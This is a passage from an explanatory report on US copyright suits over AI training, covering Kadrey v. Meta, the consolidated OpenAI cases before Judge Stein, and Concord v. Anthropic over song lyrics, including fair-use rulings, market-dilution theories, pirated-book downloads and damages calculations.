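A defendant has to prove fair use, so Meta needed evidence about the market. Its expert testified that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on the authors' sales, at least in the period shortly afterwards. In response, the authors briefly cited their own expert's report, which mentioned articles about AI-written books flooding Amazon.

Chhabria listed what the authors should have shown. They had not established whether Llama itself could write whole books, since other companies' models might have produced the AI-generated ones on Amazon. They also had not shown whether such books competed with Silverman's memoir or with Rachel Louise Snyder's study of domestic violence, or how many sales those books took. And they had not tried to show how much worse off they were than if developers had trained only on other material. That comparison is probably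 the hardest to make, because it requires estimating how well a model would write without training on the authors' books.

Judge Chhabria would have sent the fourth fair use factor to trial if the plaintiffs had offered any evidence on which a jury could find market dilution. Bloomberg Law's *AI Fair Use Loss to Meta Shows Copyright Plaintiffs How to Win* (2025) called the ruling a roadmap for future plaintiffs.

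Much of that roadmap came from the judge. He acknowledged that his remarks about most cases drew on his general understanding of the technology, and that his finding of no market harm might be "in significant tension with reality". His remarks on how other cases should come out were also dicta, meaning they weren't needed to decide this case and carry less weight than a holding. Judges elsewhere may adopt or ignore them, and Judge Stein in New York now faces a dispute over the same theory.

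On 27 June Chhabria also dismissed the authors' claim that Meta had unlawfully removed copyright notices from their books. According to *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles* (Sookman, 2025), one reason was that he had already found the copying itself to be fair use.

### Where Alsup and Chhabria disagree

| Question | Alsup, in Bartz | Chhabria, in Kadrey |
|---|---|---|
| Is training transformative? | Yes | Yes |
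| Is downloading separate from training? | Yes, if the company is building a permanent library | It is a different use, but its final purpose counts |
| Does piracy matter? | Yes, and it may defeat fair use by itself | Only if it shows bad faith or helps the pirate sites, and perhaps not even then |
| Does the lost sale of the pirated copy count? | Yes | Too little to outweigh a highly transformative use |
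| Do lost training fees count? | No | No |
| Do competing books that copy nothing count? | No | Yes, and they may decide the case |

The judges' disagreement about downloading has had the larger financial consequences so far. Chhabria wrote that calling Meta's downloads piracy "begs the question", because the fair use test is meant to determine whether the copying was unlawful. He imagined a researcher who downloads books from a shadow library to write an article about shadow libraries. That would almost certainly be fair use, he reasoned, so the source of the books cannot settle whether the copying was fair use. He admitted that such a researcher would have fewer other ways to get the books than Meta had. That difference matters because Alsup's objection was that Anthropic had stolen books it could have bought.

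Chhabria would have taken piracy more seriously if Meta's visits had supported the pirate sites, for example by bringing them advertising revenue. The authors offered no evidence of that.

Meta later argued that the two rulings differ only because Anthropic had built a general library, whereas Meta had downloaded books solely to develop its models. This argument has some merit, but Chhabria had cited Alsup's opinion as contrary authority on how to treat downloads. Imagining each judge deciding the other's case helps separate the effect of the facts from that of the judge, though the results are inference.

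If Alsup had heard Kadrey, he would almost certainly have found the training fair and said nothing to encourage claims of dilution. He would then have had to decide the question he left open in Bartz, whether pirating books is unlawful when a company uses them only for training. He had written that this was unlawful, so Meta would probably have faced a trial over its downloads. Meta had already agreed that the judge could consider certifying a class after ruling on fair use, and Alsup might well have certified one covering books from LibGen, as he did against Anthropic.

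If Chhabria had heard Bartz, he would have asked the authors for evidence of their predicted "explosion" of competing books. Anthropic would still have won on training unless the authors produced that evidence, in which case a jury would have heard the issue. Anthropic would also have had a better chance of defending its downloads, but it could still have lost because it had kept pirated books after deciding not to train on them. Chhabria excused Meta partly because he saw no evidence of copies made for another purpose.

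The $1.5 billion settlement is therefore the outcome most likely to have been different, since it followed from Alsup's view of piracy and his willingness to certify a class. Chhabria has not certified a class in *Kadrey*, and Meta has pointed to remarks suggesting he doubts he will.

### The attempt at an early appeal

In both cases, the side that lost on pirated downloads wanted the Ninth Circuit to consider the question early. Anthropic petitioned over the class and also sought permission to appeal the ruling on its pirated library, as Alsup (2025) noted when he refused to pause the case. According to Meta, he also refused permission for that appeal because the facts about how Anthropic had used the books were still unclear.

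Both sides in Kadrey changed position on an early appeal. In July 2025 the authors first favoured one and then backed away, while Meta said it would make sense if the rest of the case were paused. On 8 June 2026 the authors asked for an early appeal, and Meta opposed it, arguing that four related suits would now go ahead whatever the Ninth Circuit did.

The plaintiffs proposed a question for appeal: whether downloading from a shadow library is fair use because the company ultimately uses the works to train AI, according to both sides' *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026). They left out Chhabria's finding on dilution, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey asks Judge Chhabria to certify for interlocutory appeal to 9th Circuit* (2026) noted. That was prudent, since an appeal on dilution would have drawn attention to the evidence they had failed to provide.

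Meta (2026) said the authors had quoted Alsup's remark that piracy is "irredeemably infringing" but omitted the next sentence, in which he declined to decide the case on that basis. It added that they had waited nearly a year, and that dilution was the novel question that might deserve an appeal. The argument was shrewd because delaying the appeal also left Meta's victory on training in place.

Chhabria refused the request on 8 July in a short order, reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria denies Kadrey book authors' motion to seek an interlocutory appeal* (2026). He called the issue "difficult" and wrote that Alsup's opinion "makes a good point", which is hard to reconcile with Meta's claim that the rulings do not really conflict. But he preferred to wait for a final judgment in one of the Meta cases, which he expected soon.

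### The claim over file sharing

The authors still have a claim about what Meta may have sent to other people while it was downloading. Meta used BitTorrent, which collects pieces of a file from many users and, by default, passes them on to others. This uploading can happen during the download (which the parties call leeching) or after it (seeding). A Meta engineer wrote a script to prevent seeding but apparently not leeching. Uploading infringes the right to distribute a work, which is separate from the right to copy it, so the 2025 ruling does not cover it. Meta argues that uploading some data would not mean it uploaded any of these authors' books, and that any uploading was fair use.

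In March 2026 Chhabria let the authors add a claim that Meta had contributed to other people's infringement by uploading their books. In the *Order Granting Motion for Leave to File Fourth Amended Complaint* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), he wrote that their lawyers could have added it in November 2024 and had apparently thought of it only after reading Entrepreneur Media's complaint. He accused the lawyers of bashing Meta to distract from their own mistakes. He allowed the claim "reluctantly", largely to protect other authors, who might be unable to bring it themselves if he later certified a class that included them and the class lost on distribution. He will not open discovery on a class until the authors survive summary judgment on these claims.

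Discovery about the downloads has continued, and on 19 October Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson, who handles discovery disputes in the case, ordered Meta to identify the people behind the decisions to take books from LibGen and Anna's Archive and to use BitTorrent for it. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026), Meta must also explain how it acquired nine terabytes of shadow-library data that has since been deleted.

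The plaintiffs' opening brief on the file-sharing claims is due on 11 December 2026, and Chhabria will hear argument on 25 February 2027, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey v. Meta gets scheduling order* (2026). The first trial against Meta will be Entrepreneur Media's, set for 3 May. If that company settles, the next individual suit will take that date, PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026) reported. Entrepreneur Media pleaded market dilution from the start, so its trial could be the first where a jury hears evidence of it. If an appeal followed and took as long as the one in Ross, the Ninth Circuit would rule on dilution around the end of 2028.

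## The OpenAI cases: one New York judge for the whole group

The suits against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft reached a single judge much faster than the suits against Meta, which Judge Chhabria collected one motion at a time. In April 2025 a panel of federal judges sent twelve of the OpenAI suits, from California and New York, to Judge Sidney Stein of the Southern District of New York. In September 2026 both sides asked him to rule on whether training the models behind ChatGPT was fair use. He had not ruled by late November, and some of the briefs are not due until 18 December.

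### How the panel chose Judge Stein

Authors had sued OpenAI in both San Francisco and Manhattan. News publishers, led by the New York Times, had sued only in Manhattan. OpenAI asked the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, which decides whether to gather similar suits before one judge, to send all of them to Northern California. The other parties' positions appear in the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* (2025):

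| Party | First choice | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One judge in Northern California | |
| Microsoft | One judge in either court | |
| YouTube creators suing in California | One judge in Northern California | |
| Authors suing in California | No gathering of the suits | Northern California |
| Authors suing in New York | No gathering of the suits | New York |
| News publishers | No gathering of the suits | New York, for the news suits only |

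The panel called the publishers' fallback proposal a "nonstarter" because the news suits were already all in one district, and an MDL requires suits from more than one.

Most plaintiffs argued that their claims were too different to combine. The authors complained mainly about training. The newspapers also complained about ChatGPT's answers, while Raw Story and The Intercept, two online news outlets, complained only that OpenAI had stripped the copyright notices from their articles. The panel replied that every suit required the same evidence about how OpenAI had trained its models, and that one judge could put different claims on separate tracks.

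The plaintiffs also pointed out that Stein and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who was handling the California suits, were already coordinating. The panel praised the two judges but noted that the parties had spent much of their argument blaming each other for failing to agree on shared depositions. Lawyers had taken only four depositions, and the authors' suits alone would need at least forty more.

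The panel chose New York because eight of the twelve suits were there, and Stein because he had six of the eight and experience with multidistrict litigation. The panel did not mention his views on copyright, and his record on fair use gave little indication of how he would rule. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Bio of Judge Stein* (2025) cites a 2008 decision in which he refused to block a film that played 15 seconds of "Imagine", finding that the film-makers would probably win on fair use. They had used the song to criticise its message, and criticism is one of the purposes listed in the fair use statute.

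OpenAI therefore got the single judge it wanted, but in the other side's preferred city. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Copyright Suit Consolidation Portends Consistency, Risk* described this as a tactical win that carried risks, because Stein had already ruled against the company on important points. The article also gives an example of the disagreement the panel wanted to prevent. Three judges in the same Manhattan court had ruled differently on claims that OpenAI removed copyright notices. Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed Raw Story's claim, Judge Jed Rakoff let The Intercept's go ahead, and Stein allowed some such claims and dismissed others. McMahon told Raw Story's lawyers that if they thought Rakoff was right, they should appeal to the Second Circuit.

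### What he decides for everyone

An MDL judge can rule on class certification and summary judgment before trial. In *Lexecon v. Milberg Weiss* (1998), the Supreme Court held that the judge can't keep the suits for trial, so any that survive must go back to their home courts. But a judge can decide fair use at summary judgment, so Stein may settle the main issue in every suit before any of them goes back.

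Few suits transferred into an MDL return to their original courts. Elizabeth Chamblee Burch's *Remanding Multidistrict Litigation* (2014) reported that the panel had returned about 3.4% of transferred cases as of 2010 and 2.9% as of 2013. Many of the transferred cases were product-liability suits, in which thousands of injured people often settle together, so the rate is a rough guide to a group of about twenty copyright suits. It also matters less here because most of the suits began in Manhattan. If the Times's case goes to trial, a New York jury will hear it.

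Later suits filed against OpenAI in Manhattan join the group by going to Stein as related cases. For suits elsewhere, the panel issues a conditional transfer order, which takes effect unless a party objects within seven days. It has issued one for Emmerich Newspapers' suit in Mississippi, but another Mississippi publisher's suit was still there in November, according to the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World. The parties can also agree to a move, as they did with the OpenAI part of the journalist John Carreyrou's suit against eight companies (Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *John Carreyrou's copyright suit v. OpenAI now officially joined with MDL cases* (2026)).

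Plaintiffs who sue later have less control over their cases. In his first order for the group, Judge Stein barred anyone from seeking summary judgment without his permission (*Case Management Order No. 1*, Stein, 2025). In May 2025 he appointed lead lawyers from four firms (*Judge Picks Firms Arguing Against OpenAI in Consolidated Suit*, Bloomberg Law, 2025). When another group of newspapers sued that winter, he ordered them to explain why their case should not wait until he had ruled on summary judgment in four earlier ones (*Order*, Stein, 2025). His ruling in those four will not formally bind the later newspapers, but he will also decide their case.

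### The claims that survived

In April 2025 Stein let the publishers' main infringement claims proceed. He also let them argue that OpenAI was responsible for copying by its users, partly because the Times had attached more than 100 pages of sample outputs to its complaint (IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025)). But he held that a summary does not infringe if it shares only facts and general ideas with an article. OpenAI now relies on that holding, because most of ChatGPT's output about the news is summary.

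The authors won two rulings in October 2025. Stein allowed them to sue over ChatGPT's answers. Syracuse Law Review's *OpenAI Gets Denied Dismissal in Copyright Infringement Claim* notes that his examples included two outputs based on the work of George R.R. Martin, who wrote *Game of Thrones*. Stein also let them pursue claims that OpenAI had downloaded pirate libraries. OpenAI objected that the theory was new and came too late, but he found the underlying facts in earlier complaints, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Shake Download Claims in Books Copyright Suit* (2025). The download ruling was probably his most valuable for the authors, because Anthropic had just agreed to pay $1.5 billion over similar downloads.

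The publisher Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and Mashable, made the less common claim that OpenAI broke the law against bypassing digital locks by ignoring robots.txt, a file site owners use to ask automated crawlers to stay away. Stein rejected the claim in December 2025 because such a file does not control access, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim* (2025) reported. He also paused Ziff Davis's claims about nine newer models, including o1, o3 and GPT-5. His fair-use ruling will therefore concern older models, and OpenAI could argue in a later case that its current ones work differently.

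The publishers agreed to drop their claim about copying by users after the Supreme Court undercut it in *Cox v. Sony*, a case about an internet provider's liability for its customers' piracy. In August 2026 Stein dismissed that claim along with their trademark dilution claims, and he refused to let the Times and the Daily News newspapers add new versions of the claim about users' copying against Microsoft (Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026)). The publishers now have to prove that OpenAI and Microsoft themselves copied their work.

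### Chat logs and lawyers' messages

In Bartz and Kadrey, the authors could not show that the models gave readers copies of their books. The publishers say that ChatGPT does reproduce their articles, and the best evidence is its chat logs. According to OpenAI's chronology, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered to search a sample of 20 million and hand over only the relevant ones. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles discovery, ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026 (ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for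 OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

The results helped OpenAI more than the publishers. OpenAI reported in its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) that its expert had found 24 word-for-word reproductions of the publishers' articles in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000. The publishers' experts found similar or lower rates. The longest passages were 29 and 43 words. Even so, if a billion people each had one conversation a week, the same rate would produce about 1,200 reproductions a week.

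In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to bar OpenAI from using the sample, the source of its most persuasive number. They accused OpenAI of deleting evidence and misrepresenting how well it could search its training data, according to Copyhype (2026), a copyright blog. They also want the court to find that the logs show, or would have shown, systematic copying of their articles (The New York Times, *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI*, 2026).

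The parties also fought over what OpenAI knew. It had deleted two sets of pirated books, and Wang ordered it to share its lawyers' messages about the deletion. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026) reported that at a hearing in January 2026, Stein said it was "not a good look" that the company had changed its account. He nevertheless reversed Wang and kept the messages private. An extract in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein reverses magistrate judge's ruling on OpenAI's attorney client privilege* (2026) shows that OpenAI had promised not to tell a jury that it believed its conduct was legal. With the ruling, the authors lost what might have been their best evidence of wilful infringement, which can lead to higher damages. With its promise, OpenAI gave up its most natural defence.

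### The fair-use motions

On 4 September 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and the news publishers all asked for summary judgment. Microsoft wants judgment on every claim that the Times and the Daily News newspapers have brought against it. *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, in the marketing trade publication PPC Land, describes the publishers' 92-page brief in detail. The publishers accuse the companies of copying at several separate stages, including collecting articles, training on them, and "grounding", in which a chatbot fetches web pages to answer a question. They have identified more than 10.8 million articles, although OpenAI says the publishers' own experts found only 6.3 million in its training data.

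One of the publishers' best examples involves a research collection of more than 1.8 million Times articles, published from 1987 to 2007, which OpenAI obtained under a licence that covered only non-commercial work on language. Neither California judge had to consider copies that a developer obtained lawfully and then used for a purpose the licence did not allow.

The publishers also have a stronger argument about lost licensing fees than the authors in Bartz and Kadrey, because Stein must follow the Second Circuit's Texaco decision and several publishers already sell licences. OPB's *'The New York Times' takes OpenAI to court* (2025) lists the Associated Press, News Corp and Vox Media among the publishers with content deals with OpenAI. Stein will have to decide whether those deals show a market for training or only for access to fresh and paywalled articles.

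On market dilution, the publishers quote Judge Chhabria's remark that AI output may threaten news more than other kinds of writing. They calculate that generating a million 500-word articles would cost about $6,800 at OpenAI's prices, and they cite a company that runs 200 AI-written publications with four employees. This shows that flooding the market would be cheap, but not how many readers they have lost, or how much less convincing the articles would be if OpenAI had trained without the publishers' work, which is the comparison Chhabria asked for.

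The plaintiffs have also lost some of their evidence of dilution. They had submitted an academic paper on the subject and an expert report based on it. OpenAI objected that the plaintiffs' lawyers had funded the study without disclosing it. The plaintiffs did not oppose the objection, and Stein struck both documents in October.

OpenAI mainly argues that nobody owns facts. It says that it trained its models to learn patterns of language and information about the world, that it collected text broadly instead of targeting news, and that the publishers use its models themselves. Its economist, Avi Goldfarb, compared individual users' behaviour and found that taking up ChatGPT did not reduce their visits to the publishers' sites. The publishers' experts criticised his work but produced no study of their own. The publishers reply that OpenAI has the burden of proving the absence of harm. They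 are right, but the authors in Kadrey lost under the same rule.

OpenAI also argues, in defence of grounding, that the publishers gave implied permission for earlier copies by waiting to block its browsing tool. It announced in March 2023 that websites could block the tool with two lines in robots.txt, and the Times did not do so until April 2024. If Stein agrees, a publisher could lose the right to sue by failing to update a text file. The publishers had wanted to postpone the grounding and output claims against OpenAI until the court decided their sanctions request, but Stein told them to file by 25 November if they wanted summary judgment on those claims, so briefing runs into December.

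### The government's statement

On 1 September, three days before the motions, the Trump administration filed a statement supporting OpenAI's position on training. The statement is not binding and was apparently the government's first filing in any of the AI training suits, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026). The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) begins with national security and competition with foreign rivals. It also warns that licensing fees would leave the field to the largest technology companies and subsidise established media.

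Its argument depends on judging each use separately, which the Supreme Court required in the Warhol case. The government's lawyers treat training as one use and a chatbot's answers as another. They reason that training by itself shows nothing to the public, so it can't replace anyone's article, and that any answer that copies an article can be the subject of a separate claim. They call Chhabria's view of market dilution "deeply flawed" because he combined the two uses and counted competition from works that copy nothing. As an example, they cite Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. Under Chhabria's reasoning, they argue, Didion would have owed Hemingway money every time she published.

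Chhabria's reply to Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren also answers the Didion example. The government's argument is also inconsistent. It relies on what people do with the finished model, such as editing emails and writing scripts, to show that training is transformative and benefits the public, but it treats the harm the same model may cause as irrelevant to training. A judge who strictly separates training from the model's later use should leave out both the benefits and the harms of the model's answers, while one who considers the finished product, as the Third Circuit did in the Ross case four weeks later, should count both.

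The statement also does little to help OpenAI against the authors' claims. The government's lawyers addressed only training and acknowledged that collecting the data may raise separate questions. Judge Alsup separated uses in the same way when he held Anthropic's pirated library unlawful.

The government is also divided on dilution. The Department of Justice told Stein that the Copyright Office's support for the theory deserved no deference. The publishers asked him to give the department's view "little weight".

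### The friend-of-court briefs

In late October about fifty outside groups and individuals asked Stein for permission to file briefs. On 30 October OpenAI published excerpts from 20 filings that favoured fair use, including the government's. Rijo (2026) noted in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the company did not say how many briefs there were or mention any that supported the publishers. The Copyright Alliance's October brief supported the publishers.

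OpenAI's list includes the law professor Matthew Sag, although he filed in support of neither side. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), he argues that training is highly transformative and that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible. He also contends that existing deals do not prove a wider market exists, because companies sign them to gain access to content or to avoid lawsuits. This is the main reply to the publishers' Texaco argument, but it is stronger for millions of scattered web pages than for a few large newspaper companies, which OpenAI has shown it can negotiate with.

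Sag still rejects market dilution. He argues that a copyright belongs to one owner and covers one work, so it is poorly suited to addressing a speculative harm spread across a whole profession. He allows that a narrower harm, which he calls "indirect expressive substitution", might count in some circumstances. He also disagrees with Alsup about piracy, arguing that taking books from a disreputable source is not a separate use, though a judge may consider it when assessing market harm.

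The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, also supported neither side. It accepts that training was probably fair use but argues that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. Stein could use this distinction to follow the California judges on training and still hold OpenAI or Microsoft liable for the way their chatbots answer questions about the news. Developers would then be free to train their models, and publishers could sell access to new articles, which chatbots need to answer questions about current events.

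### What one judge changes

Combining the suits has saved a great deal of work. By March 2026 the parties had taken more than 180 depositions and produced over a million documents, according to a joint letter to Stein, *Extension Letter* (2026). Without the MDL, lawyers in New York and California might have questioned many of the same witnesses twice, and judges might have given OpenAI conflicting orders about its chat logs. A small publisher that sues now can benefit from evidence it could not have afforded to gather.

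The drawback is that a mistake on fair use would affect about twenty suits at once. Three Manhattan judges could disagree about copyright notices and leave the Second Circuit to choose between their views, but if Stein misjudges how Texaco applies to training, no other trial judge will rule differently in the OpenAI cases, and only an appeal can correct him. Appeals from his decisions in the group go to the Second Circuit, even in the suits that began in California or Mississippi, which are in the Ninth and Fifth Circuits.

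How soon the parties can appeal to that court will depend partly on who wins. In *Gelboim v. Bank of America* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff whose whole suit fails in an MDL can appeal immediately, even while the other suits continue. That would apply to any plaintiff whose claims Stein rejects entirely. If he finds OpenAI liable, the company must wait until a jury sets damages or persuade him to certify an early appeal. A mixed ruling like Alsup's would leave both sides waiting and make settlement more attractive.

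How much a settlement costs may depend on a technical point that Stein also has to decide. The publishers want statutory damages for each article. If the law instead treats a whole day's newspaper as one work, the sum falls enormously. The Times has sued over 6,030,928 articles published between 1928 and 2024, a period with about 35,000 daily issues. Assuming that it registered them all in time and proved that OpenAI copied them, the ordinary minimum would be:

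6,030,928 articles × $750 = $4.5 billion

35,000 issues × $750 = $26 million

The first figure is three times what Anthropic paid authors and publishers for half a million works, and the second is less than many companies spend on a case of this size. Until Stein chooses between them, neither side can reasonably estimate the value of the Times's claim.

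## Concord v. Anthropic and whether other courts follow the first rulings

In Concord v. Anthropic, Judge Eumi Lee must decide whether a developer may train a language model on copyrighted works without permission, a question that Judges Alsup and Chhabria of the same court answered in June 2025. Neither ruling binds her, so her decision will be the best test so far of whether one trial judge's view persuades the next. The music companies Universal Music Group, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic over song lyrics in October 2023, and Anthropic has since won on training in the case before Alsup. Both sides asked for summary judgment in spring 2026, and Lee heard the motions on 21 October. Coverage through early November reported no ruling on fair use.

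Observers had expected her to rule much sooner. In July 2025, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Which judge will decide fair use next in AI copyright litigation?* (2025) named her the judge most likely to rule next, and the only one who could do so by the end of the year.

### The lyrics to 499 songs

The publishers say that Anthropic copied their lyrics to train Claude, and that Claude copied them again when it gave them to users. Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on 23 March, covers 499 songs. The publishers' investigators asked Claude for each song's lyrics and got exact or nearly exact copies. Claude also reproduced lyrics in response to dozens of less direct prompts, including requests for new songs based on old ones.

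This evidence is the largest difference between the lyrics case and the two book cases. The plaintiffs in Bartz did not allege that Claude had given anyone a copy of their work, and in Kadrey no Llama model produced more than 50 words from any plaintiff's book. When Alsup ruled, Music Business Worldwide's *Court rules Anthropic's use of copyrighted books to train AI is fair* noted that the music companies' suit focused on what Claude produces.

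Anthropic answers that the person who types the prompt makes the copy, and that the publishers' own agents typed many of the prompts. It also says it has long used guardrails against reproducing lyrics and later strengthened them, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). The publishers reply that the guardrails show Anthropic controls what Claude produces. They quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who testified that models shouldn't output copyrighted content because doing so is against the law.

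Whether Anthropic or its users make the copies in Claude's output matters more now than it did when the suit began. The publishers had also claimed that Anthropic was responsible for infringement by its users, but they dropped those claims the night before Anthropic filed its brief. If Judge Lee decides that users made the copies, the publishers will have no remaining infringement claim over Claude's output.

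At the maximum damages for wilful infringement, 499 songs would cost Anthropic about $75 million, one-twentieth of the Bartz settlement. Either side can therefore afford to lose and appeal. An appeal would let the Ninth Circuit review a ruling on training, which it did not get to do in Bartz.

### How each side uses Bartz and Kadrey

Anthropic relies on the outcome of both rulings. It argues that the lyrics were among billions of protected works from which Claude learned, and that such training is transformative, as both judges found. It adds that the lyrics came in with ordinary web text, which suggests it never set out to collect them.

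The publishers criticise the two rulings in one part of their brief and rely on them in another. They mainly criticise both judges for asking what each company did with text in general. They argue that the Supreme Court's Warhol decision requires a judge to examine how the defendant used the plaintiff's own works. On that view, it doesn't matter that Claude can write computer code or interpret radiology images, because nobody has shown that song lyrics helped it do either. The publishers also say that Alsup ignored the commercial nature of the training and that Chhabria mentioned it but gave it no weight.

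A model learns from all its training text together, so a developer could rarely trace any skill to one book or song. If developers had to show that link, as the argument about specific works implies, nearly every copyright owner could win the first fair use factor by pointing out that the model's other uses have nothing to do with the owner's work. The publishers have better evidence in Anthropic's internal records, which they say show that the company trained Claude on lyrics so that it could answer requests for lyrics.

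Anthropic says it has no particular need for the publishers' lyrics. In their August reply, the publishers argue that a company that doesn't need a work has no justification for copying it, as PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026) summarises. The Bartz plaintiffs had made a similar argument and lost, because Alsup thought it enough that a model needs a great deal of text. Six weeks after the publishers' reply, the Third Circuit ruled in Ross that ease does not justify copying. Judge Lee doesn't have to follow that ruling, but it gives the publishers an appeals court's support on a point that Alsup decided the other way.

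The publishers had already cited Judge Bibas's trial ruling in Ross, calling his treatment of the first factor "more instructive" than the California rulings. Bibas found no transformative use because Ross copied the headnotes to build a competing product, and the publishers say Anthropic did the same with lyrics.

On the fourth factor, the publishers rely on the judges they criticised. They quote Alsup's remark that infringing copies in Claude's output would have made Bartz "a different case", and they use Chhabria's theory of market dilution at length. Kadrey is the only trial court ruling their brief cites throughout, as it does Warhol and three other appellate decisions. The brief cites Bartz on only three pages. The publishers could choose selectively because one trial judge's reasoning does not bind another.

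### Dilution and licences in the music business

Dilution works differently in music because of how streaming services pay. Services such as Spotify divide a fixed pool of money among rights holders according to each one's share of plays. Suppose a service has $1 million to share out and listeners play human-written songs 100 million times, so that each play earns one cent. AI-written songs then attract 10 million extra plays from people who would otherwise have listened to nothing. Each play now earns:

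$1,000,000 ÷ 110,000,000 = 0.91 cents

The human songwriters together lose about $91,000, even though their songs are played no less often. A novelist loses money only when someone buys another book instead of hers.

The publishers still have to connect such losses to the copying. Many AI songs on streaming services may have been made without Claude, since companies such as Suno sell tools that generate whole recordings. Under Chhabria's approach, the publishers would also have to estimate how well Claude would write lyrics if it had never trained on theirs. In March 2026, the month the publishers filed their motion, Universal told investors that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue". The publishers reply that the legal test is what would happen if the conduct became widespread, so they need not show that harm has already occurred.

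The publishers' evidence on licences is stronger than the authors' was, at least for lyrics that Claude repeats. They license lyrics to services such as LyricFind and Musixmatch, which supply them to search engines and websites, and that market existed before chatbots. A user who gets the words to a song from Claude doesn't need those sites, so the lost fees don't depend on the circular argument that both California judges rejected.

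Fees for training are harder to claim. The publishers say that copyright owners have made hundreds of deals with AI developers, and that they have licensed songs to Udio and Klay Vision, two AI music companies. They cite VHT v. Zillow, a Ninth Circuit case in which licences for a handful of works helped show that a market was more than hypothetical. Anthropic denies that the publishers can claim any market for training licences. A licence for a music generator is also weak evidence of what the maker of a general-purpose chatbot would pay for lyrics.

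Trade groups for book publishers and authors backed the music companies, arguing that unlicensed training interferes with the deals copyright owners are signing (Publishers Weekly, *Publishers, media groups back Concord Music Group's suit against Anthropic*, 2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, technology trade groups and a group of copyright professors supported Anthropic. The list of briefs in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I* discloses that the blog's author took part in one of the professors' briefs, which is relevant to its commentary on the case.

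### The October hearings

At an all-day hearing on 21 October, Judge Lee seemed open to Anthropic's defence and said that "mash-up" lyrics, in which Claude mixes existing lyrics with other text, might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. She also asked how to "slice and dice" the case.

The remark about mash-ups was unfavorable to the publishers, who had called such output unlicensed remixing, but it would be hard to turn into a ruling. In Dr. Seuss v. ComicMix (2020), the Ninth Circuit rejected fair use for a book that mixed Dr. Seuss's work with *Star Trek*. Judge Lee has to follow that decision, so she would need to explain why Claude's mash-ups are different.

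EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) reported that she also asked the publishers how Claude's ability to write lyrics supported their claim of a threat to demand for their songs. Their lawyer, Matt Oppenheim, said Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics over six months, or about 650 a day. That number doesn't show how many of those lyrics became songs or whether anyone would otherwise have paid a songwriter. Anthropic's lawyer, Sonal Mehta, argued that the publishers had identified no specific market harm from Claude or any other large language model.

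At another hearing on 30 October, Judge Lee called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and said she could not get clear answers about the categories of output in dispute, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Her remarks at the two hearings are compatible, because a judge who may find some kinds of output fair and others not needs to know exactly what the kinds are. Judges also test arguments that they later reject, so neither hearing is a reliable guide to the result.

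### Pirated books and the second suit

Bartz led the publishers to seek new claims before it had any effect on fair use. In August 2025 they asked to add claims that Anthropic had used BitTorrent to download pirated books containing their lyrics. They said they had learned of this from Alsup's rulings, according to PayAuthors' *Judge denies music publishers' request to add BitTorrent claims* (2026).

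The publishers did get some of the evidence. On 8 September 2025, a magistrate judge ordered Anthropic to give them the contents of its two pirated libraries and the unredacted briefs from Bartz (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge orders Anthropic to give music publishers the text and metadata*, 2026). But a month later Judge Lee refused to let them add the claims because she saw no sign that they had investigated diligently (Miller, *Anthropic won't face US claims over shadow libraries from music publishers*, 2025).

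The publishers then brought the claims in a separate suit in January 2026, which covers more than 20,000 songs and also names Amodei and Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann. The maximum damages for wilful infringement would exceed $3 billion, about forty times the most Anthropic could owe over the 499 songs.

In August 2026 Anthropic and Amodei asked Judge Lee to dismiss parts of this suit. Anthropic argued that the complaint gave no example of Claude reproducing any of the 20,517 songs that were not in the earlier case. Amodei argued that the complaint contained no facts showing he had copied anything himself. The publishers answered that he had directed employees to torrent the books, and that a chief executive who does that is directly liable. PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not challenge the claim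 that it had torrented books.

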